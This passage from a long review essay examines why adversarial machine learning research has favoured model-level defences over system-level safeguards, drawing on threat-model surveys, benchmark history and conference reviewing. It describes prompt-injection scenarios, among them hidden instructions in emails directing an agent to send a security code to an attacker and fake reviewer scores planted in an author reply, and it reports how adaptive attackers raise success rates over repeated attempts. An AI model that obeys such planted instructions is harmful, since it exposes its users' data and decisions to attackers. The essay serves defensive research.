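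This history doesn't divide neatly by discipline, however. Dalvi's group and Lowd and Meek, who accounted for the attacker's costs, published at a data mining conference, while security researchers contributed a good deal to the narrower problem. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) traces the standard threat model to a 2017 attack by Carlini and David Wagner that broke the best defenses of the time. Carlini and Wagner published that attack at IEEE S&P, one of the four big security conferences. Since security researchers also adopted the bounded problem once it existed, machine learning researchers ignoring security can't fully explain the focus on the model.

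### What real attackers do

Most papers stayed with the bounded problem, but some researchers tried to bring the subject closer to practice using the same methods. They designed glasses frames that fooled face recognition and stickers that made a network misread road signs. A 2018 competition on "unrestricted" adversarial examples accepted any image as long as people agreed about what it showed.

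In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also from 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues examined the reasons those papers gave for their work. They found that most of the security scenarios in the papers didn't match the problem being studied. They found no realistic case in which an attacker needed the change to the input to be imperceptible. Often a much cruder attack would work, such as knocking over a stop sign so that a self-driving car misses it.

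Evtimov and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, reached a similar view after examining deployed systems with millions of users. They had full access and found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate wouldn't fix those weaknesses. For example, one model might fail to reject an invalid input and pass its output to a second model that wasn't designed to handle it.

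They also found that attackers seldom succeed on the first attempt, even if they know every component and every weight, so they suggested that a system should stop accepting inputs after several wrong ones, as a bank machine does with PINs. In video, they noticed that a physical adversarial object often fooled the network in one frame and failed in the next. A system could treat that inconsistency as a warning. Both safeguards leave the model unchanged and use information that the bounded problem omits.

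This was one company's experience, and the team didn't think ordinary security practice would carry over easily. Checking for invalid inputs is a basic precaution in most software, but it is hard to do for photographs because nobody can write down what a valid photograph looks like. Even so, the team concluded that defenses that change the model had not substantially improved the security of real systems.

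Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues made the same complaint in their 2022 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They argued that attackers in practice rely on simple tricks and guesswork and have little use for the optimization methods in research papers. For example, an attacker who can fool a phishing detector by blurring a company's logo doesn't need to compute gradients.

The critics had weaker evidence about what attackers could do than about what they actually did. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) studied what attackers could do in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, using an anonymous survey of 271 people who build AI systems in industry. They took the six attacks that researchers had studied most, including adversarial examples and training-data poisoning, listed the access each one requires, and asked respondents whether outsiders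 could get that access to their systems.

All six attacks were possible against some of the systems, which suggests that the academic threat models are not entirely unrealistic. But papers often assumed that the attacker could control an implausibly large share of the training data or make implausibly many queries. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, social media and Slack groups, so their respondents may not represent the industry. Their survey also measures only whether attacks are possible, not how often they happen.

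### Whether a firm should pay for a robust model

Models that resist adversarial examples usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. For this reason, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't use robust models, even as a precaution.

Suppose a normal model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and a robust version is less accurate by z. Assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The normal model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only if z is less than pA. For example, if the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, pA is 0.95 percentage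 points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate. This calculation leaves out the expense of the extra training.

Raff and colleagues recognize that the argument depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. A bank that mistakenly lends to an honest customer may get the money back, while a fraudster will have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss of accuracy becomes kpA/(1 − p + kp). For k = 10 and the earlier figures, this is about 8.7 percentage points, roughly nine times as much as before. The argument therefore works best for companies that few people want to attack and that lose little when attacked, and much less well for banks.

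Raff and colleagues also note that some attacks have cheaper remedies. A company worried about tampering with its training data can use cryptographic signatures to check that the data hasn't changed. Many of the firms they have in mind may not be able to build a robust model anyway. In an earlier study they cite, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to the work.

### The case for a simplified problem

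These criticisms make a strong case that the bounded problem is a poor guide to protecting a product. They are less damaging if researchers studied it to understand neural networks, as physicists study frictionless planes to understand motion. Carlini told a group of AI alignment researchers that nobody is going to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, but that the example matters because it shows something basic about how these models behave.

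Researchers also have practical reasons to study small, bounded changes to a model's inputs. A classifier that can't handle small changes is unlikely to handle large ones, so robustness to small changes is necessary for robustness in the real world, though not sufficient. Setting a bound also lets researchers compare two defenses on the same terms. Attacks are a useful test for accidental failures too, because if someone who is trying hard to make a model fail can't do it, chance is unlikely to do it either.

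The simplification also led to methods that researchers could hardly have developed without it, such as adversarial training. The bounded problem defines the full set of attacks as every image within ε of the original, and a computer can search that set for the worst case by following the gradient. Aleksander Madry and colleagues turned this into a standard training method in 2017.

Certified defenses go further because they come with a proof that no permitted attack can succeed. In randomized smoothing, the software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far an attacker would have to alter the image to change the result. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least p (above one half), no alteration with a straight-line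 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the vote. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is about 1.16.

This guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which most security measures don't do, but it applies only to small changes. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over a color photo of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each color value by less than one brightness step out of 255. The guarantee doesn't protect against an attack that uses a sticker.

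The bounded problem has itself proved very hard. Carlini estimated that researchers had written about 9,000 papers on it in ten years, some of them proposing defenses that others soon broke. Robust accuracy on a standard set of small images rose steadily until about 2020, then nearly leveled off over the next four years. Carlini suggested that the problem might be too hard because it gives the attacker complete knowledge of the model and control over every pixel.

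Critics can cite that record as evidence that the field spent a decade on an unrealistic problem and didn't solve it. Defenders can reply that such a stubborn failure on so simple a problem is an important discovery, and a warning to anyone who plans to rely on a model's good behavior under attack. On this view, research on the bounded problem may have helped system-level safeguards most by showing how much model-level fixes leave undone.

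### Language models have no epsilon

The definition of an attack that kept research on image classifiers manageable doesn't carry over to chatbots. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, 2025) explains why. An image classifier is supposed to give different answers for a cat and a dog, so replacing the cat with a dog isn't an attack, and the attacker has to stay close to the original picture. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the user asks, so any text could be an attack, however much it differs from an original prompt.

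Success is also hard to define. It is easy to check whether an image classifier has labeled a cat "guacamole," but no formula determines whether a language model's answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, which can produce misleading results. A defense that blocks every answer the same judge flags as harmful would get a perfect score by definition. Prompt injection is somewhat easier to measure, since researchers can check whether the assistant carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email, but the hidden instruction can still take any form.

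Gradient-based attacks work less well on text than on images. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so an automated attack has to search through an enormous number of separate options. According to Rando and colleagues, attacks written by hand still outperform automated ones. This makes adversarial training harder for text than it was for images.

Rando and colleagues also suggest that studying the model itself makes results easier to reproduce, a reason that has little to do with careers or protection. They accept that the filters and other safeguards companies now put around their models have clearly helped users, but these additions make the product hard to study. The company may change it without notice, so an attack that worked on Monday may fail on Tuesday without anyone outside knowing why. A model that researchers can download stays the same from one experiment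 to the next, so scientists who care about reproducible results will prefer it, even if they believe the surrounding software does more to keep people safe.

Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. For the second aim, they would like more small, formal problems, perhaps with attacks limited to a fixed number of words at the start of a prompt. Such problems would make progress easier to measure, but they would probably also repeat what happened with images, because researchers get credit mainly for changing the model when a problem specifies only a model and a set of permitted inputs.

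They consider the reply that newer language models are already harder to attack than older ones. They answer that models have become better at resisting typical attacks, but a determined attacker can still get harmful output from most of them. Which of these matters more depends on whether a single success is enough for the attacker, as it would be for someone stealing files through an email assistant.

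The version for the 2026 ICML conference has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Its abstract makes the weaker claim that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". Most of the abstract's argument is unchanged from 2025. It is a position paper, and the title's claim is hard to test if, as the same researchers maintain, nobody has a reliable way to measure progress.

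### A shared conference

The two communities have had a regular meeting place since 2023, when the IEEE held its first Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). The paper by Apruzzese and colleagues appeared there that year. The conference accepts work on attacking and defending models and on how people use them in practice, so authors can expect referees from both machine learning and security. But SaTML is far smaller than NeurIPS or ICML, and it probably hasn't yet done much to change what most researchers work on.

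## How benchmarks favor work on the model

Robust accuracy gave researchers who study altered images a single number for comparing defenses. Much of machine learning depends on similar scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks let researchers submit a new model but not a new set of permissions. This gives researchers a reason to work on the model even if they have no opinion on whether that is the best way to make a product safer.

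### A slot for a model

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit from a small grayscale image. The dataset is split into training and test images, and the metric is the share of test images a model identifies correctly. The best models now reach about 99.87%, so researchers consider MNIST solved.

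Let f be the model, xᵢ a test input, yᵢ the correct answer and ℓ a rule that measures how wrong an output is. With n test cases, the model's error is

R(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Only f in this formula differs between researchers. A researcher with a new way to train models can produce a new f, run the standard test and compare the result with everyone else's. If the new model beats the best earlier one, the researcher has a publishable result that referees can quickly understand. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the phrase "iron rule" for this practice of justifying a new method largely by showing that it beats the previous best.

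A permission scheme does not obviously fit the formula. For example, a rule might stop the email assistant from sending private files once it has read a stranger's message. To test the rule, a researcher needs a mailbox, some tools, a set of user requests, a set of attacks and a way to tell whether the user got what they asked for. Another team may be building a coding agent with different tools, for which the rule makes no sense. If each team builds its own test, nobody can compare the results, even if the rules work well.

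Benchmarks can test classifiers that screen text nearly as well as they test the main model, because classifiers also take an input and return an answer that software can mark right or wrong. If benchmarks shape what researchers do, work on system-level safeguards should include many classifiers and few permission schemes. Counts of published papers suggest this pattern, though researchers might also avoid permission schemes because they consider them old technology.

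Most safety benchmarks follow the standard format. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only for risks the designers had defined in advance, often with a fixed list of prompts, and that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Weaknesses in how models use tools remain largely unexplored. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, reports a related complaint that benchmarks usually test a model once, by itself, although people use it together with other software. Because this review deliberately collected criticism, it shows what critics object to but not how common each fault is.

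Even models can be hard to compare on benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, 63.2% of which were each highlighted by only one developer. Companies can choose the tests that make their models look good, so easy, fair comparisons are more typical of academic papers than of product launches.

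### A contest in speech recognition

Benchmarks became central to AI for reasons that had little to do with safety. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace their rise to DARPA, the US military's research agency. Until the 1980s, DARPA gave leading AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. The laboratories disagreed about what intelligence was and had no accepted way to determine whose approach worked better. Program managers who couldn't judge the research looked for clues in how nervous the speakers seemed. In the late 1980s, after years of inflated promises, much of this funding ended.

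In 1985 a DARPA program manager named Allen Sears, who had a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would write software to transcribe recordings it had never processed. The team whose software transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

Another program manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a statistical model, an approach that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and easily the next. Contests soon spread to other areas, including computer vision. Koch and Peterson report that a record score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine learning conferences.

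Some researchers argue that the focus on benchmarks made progress faster and research narrower. Earlier papers often plotted accuracy against the amount of training data, so methods that learned from few examples got credit for it. Tables that reported only accuracy largely replaced those plots. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and from 2013 research on neural networks grew rapidly while research on rival methods stagnated. Because researchers were aiming for record scores, the safest career choice was to make a small improvement to the current best method.

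Koch and Peterson base this history on 45 interviews, archival documents and a keyword analysis of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading conferences and other venues. The interviews include officials who introduced the contests, so they are good evidence of what DARPA wanted, although people may misremember events from decades earlier. The keyword analysis shows that research narrowed, but it can't show that benchmarks were the cause. Benchmarks coexisted with a wide variety of methods for about 25 years, and research narrowed when researchers gained access to much larger datasets and to graphics chips that could train large networks.

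Koch and Peterson discuss these other causes at length. The abstract of the later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and neural networks as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where large networks excelled, and the networks were so hard to interpret that researchers had trouble judging them any other way.

This is only indirect evidence about safety research. The study covers AI research in general, and the methods that lost ground after 2012, such as decision trees and support vector machines, were also models. The history shows that a shared benchmark can draw researchers towards the methods that score best on it, but not that researchers gave up on permission checks because those had no benchmark.

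### What a list of old attacks misses

A fixed dataset works well for handwritten digits because people don't change how they write a 7 when a model learns to read it, but attackers change their methods when the old ones fail. Suppose a developer trains an email assistant on 1,000 known prompt injections and tests it on another 200 from the same collection. A good score shows that the assistant can resist attacks like those in the collection, but not that it can resist whatever attackers try next.

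A rule that blocks all outgoing mail scores the same against old attacks and new ones, because it doesn't depend on their wording. A fixed list of attacks therefore makes the trained assistant look better, relative to the rule, than it would against an attacker who adapts. The same is true of a classifier trained on old attacks, so a fixed list favors anything that learns from examples, whether or not it is inside the main model.

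*Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 ICML conference paper by Jain, Hartmann and Li, measures how much an attacker gains by adapting. In each of its 21 scenarios, a model does a job while an attacker controls part of what the model reads. In one, the model decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes an author's reply that contains fake reviewer scores. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each of the nine pairings played five contests per scenario, for a total of 945.

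The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could use the defender's earlier replies to plan the next attempt. The defender had no memory of earlier attempts. The table shows the attack success rate against each defender.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
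| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have rated all three models as almost perfectly secure. Success was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so 15 is not a natural stopping point either. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues posted on the conference website gives a slightly higher range after 15 attempts, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

More attempts would help even an attacker who learned nothing from failure, so Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios to separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none of 36, so at least in these scenarios the gain came from learning.

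They also saved 62 successful series of attacks and replayed them. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other models. A benchmark made of attacks that beat last year's model could therefore make this year's model look much safer than it is.

The gap between the first attempt and the fifteenth comes partly from the experiment's design, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. The models in the main experiment also only wrote text and had no working tools, so it couldn't test how well a permission check would have worked.

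Two other experiments show that changes outside the weights can matter. In one, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember earlier attempts, although a real attacker could get around this by opening a new session unless the provider linked the sessions. In the other, an open competition, every team used the same open-weight model but wrote its own software to handle prompts, memory and outputs. Attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defending teams. Some of that difference probably comes from better-worded prompts, which only help as far as the model follows them.

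### Safety scores that rise with capability

A benchmark can also reward work on the model by giving higher safety scores to models that are simply more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, found by principal component analysis, and it captured about 71% of the variation.

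Next they ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge. Tests of bias and jailbreaking had much weaker or negative correlations. Flattery got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67.

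Scores on about half the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could raise its score on one of these by training a larger model and then describe the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The company would not raise its score by improving its permissions.

Scores on fixed tests seem especially likely to track a model's ordinary accuracy. Among vision models, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on a fixed set of difficult photographs, but −0.42 with scores on attacks generated using each model's gradient.

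A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities may still measure safety. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, for example, which would be good for users. Ren and colleagues argue that when the correlation is high, safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't fix. Their figures come from models available in 2024, so the correlations may have changed.

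Later researchers tried to build better measures and found new problems. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scored lying under pressure separately from factual errors. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a model's honesty score on this benchmark doesn't rise just because it knows more.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe correlated at only 0.16. Whether a benchmark tracks capability can therefore depend on which score its designers report.

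F1 has a worse problem, because it can reward a program that always answers "unsafe". F1 combines the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, the program scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69 and beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored.

Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm and the worst at recognizing safe records on R-Judge. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can score well by being too incompetent to do harm. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks test different behaviors and needn't agree, but a developer who relies on one of them to pick a safe model may choose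 badly. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites another study from that year, by Gringras, in which results on one safety benchmark were almost no help in predicting results on others.

### Hardt's defense of benchmarks

In an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt says he thinks benchmarks have been the main way machine learning advances. He holds this view even though he accepts the usual complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite people to game the score and serve the interests of large companies.

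The best evidence that benchmarks can identify better methods is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores don't. Researchers found that models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and the much larger ImageNet. They also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the important ImageNet models on it from scratch, the order was the same. The scores themselves still shouldn't be taken literally.

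This is a strong answer to people who dismiss benchmarks as artificial. But Hardt thinks that language models have made rankings less reliable. Developers train them on much of the internet, so one model may have been trained on more material resembling the test than another. Hardt suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing it. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model can also change the order of the best ones. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, researchers are running out of ways to check the answers.

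Hardt's defense also concerns comparisons between models. Even a perfectly reliable ranking of models can't show whether the best one is safer than an average one with fewer permissions, unless the same test includes both.

### A simulated office that scores both

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test that allows this comparison for prompt injection. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, a calendar and file storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. An agent gets a user's request and a set of working tools. Some of the emails, web pages or files it reads contain an attacker's instructions.

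The first version of the benchmark has 97 user requests and 27 attacker goals. It pairs every request with every goal in the same setting. The workspace setting has 40 requests and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases. For example, the user might ask how many appointments they have today while a hidden instruction tells the agent to send a security code to the attacker. The other three settings add 105, 140 and 144 cases, for a total of 629. Later versions have more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

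AgentDojo measures usefulness without any attack as the share of 97 user requests that the agent completes. Usefulness under attack is the share of 629 attack cases in which the agent completes the request and the attack causes no side effects. The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker's goal is met. If an injection confuses the agent so much that it achieves neither the user's request nor the attacker's goal, usefulness under attack falls but the attack success rate doesn't rise.

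Reporting both usefulness and attack success prevents a useless assistant from scoring well. An assistant with no tools would have an attack success rate of zero but complete almost none of the requests. A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence, as it can on AgentHarm. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

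An ordinary program checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether each job was done. In the security code example, the program can check whether a message containing the code went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo can test any software that takes a user's request and a set of tools and tries to complete the task. A researcher can test a retrained model, or an unchanged model with new software around it. For example, *StepGuard* (2026) tests a separate guard model on AgentDojo that screens tool calls before they run.

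Debenedetti and colleagues included a simple form of least privilege called a tool filter. The model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted material, and the software withholds the rest. The filter worked well in their tests, but it can't help when the agent has to discover which tools it needs as it works, or when the tools required for the user's request are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases.

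AgentDojo also avoids a fixed list of attacks, on the grounds that it is very easy to build a defense that stops any particular attack but fails against others. Researchers can add their own attacks and count a case as a success for the attacker if any attack in a collection works. But researchers who test a defense only against the attacks that came with the software are still using a fixed list.

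AgentDojo shows that a benchmark can include a standard way to test permissions, at least for common office tasks. Building it took much more work than writing a list of prompts, because Debenedetti and colleagues had to create 74 tools, fill the simulated accounts with data and write a check for every request and attacker goal. The benchmark still can't test some system-level safeguards. No person takes part, so it can't show whether a busy user would read an approval prompt or click through it. Nothing carries over from one request to the next either, which leaves out injections that wait for a later task with more useful tools.

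If the lack of a benchmark was the main obstacle to research on permissions, that research should have grown after AgentDojo appeared in June 2024. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, which runs to July 2025, has only five labels for limits on tools. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because a year is a short time for a new benchmark to change a field. A count covering 2026 would be a much better test.

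## What machine learning conferences publish and reward

Even when a benchmark shows that a permission scheme works, its designers need a conference to publish the paper. Critics suspect that machine learning conferences prefer new ways to train a model and dismiss careful combinations of known safeguards as mere engineering. There is good evidence that the papers these conferences publish emphasize new methods and better scores, but much weaker evidence that reviewers reject system-level work.

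### How a paper gets in

ICLR, one of the three leading machine learning conferences, publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews from the 2024 and 2025 conferences. Three to five reviewers, usually four, read each paper. They list its strengths and weaknesses, score its soundness, presentation and contribution, and give it an overall rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The authors can reply, and the reviewers can then change their scores before the organizers decide which papers to accept. The two conferences accepted about 31% of papers.

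Papers accepted as posters, the ordinary form of acceptance, had an average rating of 6.26, and rejected papers had 4.79. If one of four reviewers gives a paper 3 instead of 8, its average falls by 1.25, which is most of that gap. A single reviewer who considers a paper unoriginal can therefore cause it to be rejected.

Review decisions are also erratic. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) lists important papers that conferences first rejected, including the one that introduced Adam, a very widely used training method. NeurIPS also rejected a paper on weaknesses in safety training that later won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025 without major changes. Conferences reject model-level work too, so one researcher's story about a rejected permission scheme is weak evidence of bias against system-level work.

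Researchers care about acceptance decisions partly because employers do. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) describes acceptance at NeurIPS and ICML as a valuable commodity that people use to evaluate researchers. Kargaran and colleagues note that conference papers carry unusual weight in computer science compared with journal articles. Neither study measures how much an accepted paper improves someone's chance of getting a job or a grant. The effect on hiring is widely accepted, but the effect on funding is an assumption.

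### What counts as new

One paper about the email assistant might introduce a training objective that halves the attack success rate. Another might leave the model unchanged and describe a system that withholds tools the task doesn't need, labels private files and asks the user to approve mail to unfamiliar addresses. Even if the second assistant were much safer, a referee could fairly object that every technique in it is decades old and that the result may not carry over to a coding agent. The first paper gives other researchers a method they can apply to their own models. Conferences exist to publish new knowledge, so a referee can prefer the first paper without believing that it protects users better.

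Bronwyn Woods, then at the security company Duo, described this preference in a short workshop paper, *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018), which divides applied machine learning into the problem, the data and the algorithm. Nearly every conference's call for papers asks for "novel" research but few define the term, and Woods thought people mostly took it to mean a new algorithm or model. A graduate student gets credit for a new model that beats old ones on a public dataset. An industry data scientist does better by using an established algorithm and finding out where it fails for real users, but has trouble publishing what they learn. A permission scheme fits Woods's division even less well, because it changes what happens after the algorithm produces its answer.

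More recent work on reviewing is consistent with this. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a checklist, based on past reviews, that lists a perceived lack of novelty among the most common reasons for rejection. One of its questions is whether reviewers criticized the paper as "a straightforward application of existing work". Reviewers could easily make that criticism of the second email paper.

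Kargaran and colleagues tried to measure how much such criticism matters. They had a language model label the strengths and weaknesses in reviews of 4,000 papers, then fitted a statistical model to predict each reviewer's rating from those labels and the review's length. Criticism of a paper's novelty and contribution had the largest average weight, at 0.47, followed by criticism of its experiments at 0.32. But the predictions were poor, with an average F1 score of 0.49 across four groups of ratings, compared with 0.43 using review length alone. The weights also can't establish what caused a low rating, since a reviewer who dislikes a paper for another reason may call it "not novel" because that is a respectable objection.

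Objections that a paper lacks novelty seem unusually hard to answer. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers. Execution problems, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, accounted for 48% of rejections, problems with novelty or significance for 35%, and both for 17%. They also built an AI system that revises papers by running new experiments and rewriting the text. On 30 ICLR papers (25 rejected and 5 borderline acceptances), it resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea.

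That difference exists partly because Vats and colleagues told the system not to change a paper's central contribution, whereas human authors are free to change theirs. But if a paper's main claim is that three familiar safeguards work well together, its authors can't add much novelty without writing a different paper.

Some evidence counts against the idea that conferences filter out particular kinds of research. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) sorted machine learning papers by research strategy, such as building a known structure into a model or testing an assumption that other researchers take for granted. It also grouped 711 rejected papers separately, and every group matched a strategy already found among the papers as a whole. It concluded that using a different kind of strategy doesn't explain rejection. However, about 40% of the rejected papers didn't fit any group, and the strategies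 don't separate model-level fixes from system-level safeguards, so the analysis could miss a bias against permission schemes.

### One hundred highly cited papers

Birhane and colleagues studied the field's values more directly by examining the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and recorded which qualities each sentence presented as desirable.

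The team started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, tried them on ten papers, and added new values as they found them. They discussed these additions until everyone agreed, then coded the rest of the papers, more than 3,500 sentences in all. Two people coded 40% of the papers independently. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a value was present, but that includes many cases where it plainly wasn't. Corrected for chance, agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.45. The ranking of values is more reliable than any single label because the coders agreed much better on which values were most common overall.

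Performance appeared most often, in 96% of the papers. Generalization came next, in 89%, just ahead of continuity with earlier research, in 88%. Quantitative evidence appeared in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Most of the papers (68%) didn't mention any need in society, and 98% didn't mention that the work could do harm.

Novelty ranked only sixth, but the kind of novelty matters more than the rank. Birhane and colleagues found that the papers mostly stressed a new method or a new theoretical result. Very few presented a new application of a known method or a new synthesis as their main merit. The researchers' coding scheme did include a label for "unifying ideas or integrating components". But one sentence that received it connects a new approximation of neural networks to an existing theory of how they train, which is very different from combining a mail filter with an approval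 step.

Generalization may be an even bigger obstacle for system-level safeguards than novelty. Researchers can claim that a training method works for many models and tasks, whereas a paper about permissions has to show that its design principle applies to other systems even though its specific rules don't. This is a reasonable requirement for a research paper, but it is harder to meet than showing a better score on a second dataset.

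Birhane and colleagues established how successful authors present their work. Authors probably write partly to please referees, but they may also sincerely value new methods. The study doesn't show how referees treat unsuccessful papers, because all 100 papers were accepted and then cited many times. Most of the papers had nothing to do with safety, and they predate AI agents with access to email and files.

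### Values in other fields of computer science

If systems and security researchers stress novelty as much as machine learning researchers do, machine learning's values can't explain much of its preference for model-level fixes. Jiang, August and colleagues extended Birhane's approach to 32 computer science subfields in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025). They covered 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022 in 86 conferences and other venues.

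They reduced the list of values to ten, labeled 1,032 sentences by hand, and built classifiers that look for characteristic words and phrases. F1 scores on test sentences ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 across the ten values, which is good enough to compare large groups of papers but not to judge individual ones.

The traditional systems fields of operating systems and computer architecture emphasized efficiency and performance, while AI fields such as computer vision emphasized performance, generalizability and novelty. This fits the critics' account fairly well, since a researcher who presents a known safeguard with very little slowdown would be appealing to what the systems fields value.

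But Jiang and colleagues don't give figures for each field, so readers can't tell how large the difference is. They also don't report a result for security, the field that matters most here. Writing habits could explain some of the gap. The researchers count phrases like "propose a technique" as signs of novelty, but a systems researcher might describe an equally original design as something the team built and measured. Jiang and colleagues have published their data and code, so someone could run the comparison with security.

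### Thirteen broken defenses

Another complaint about conferences is that they accept defenses that don't work. Carlini (2020) described in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* how he and three colleagues spent two months attacking 13 recent defenses against adversarial examples and broke all of them.

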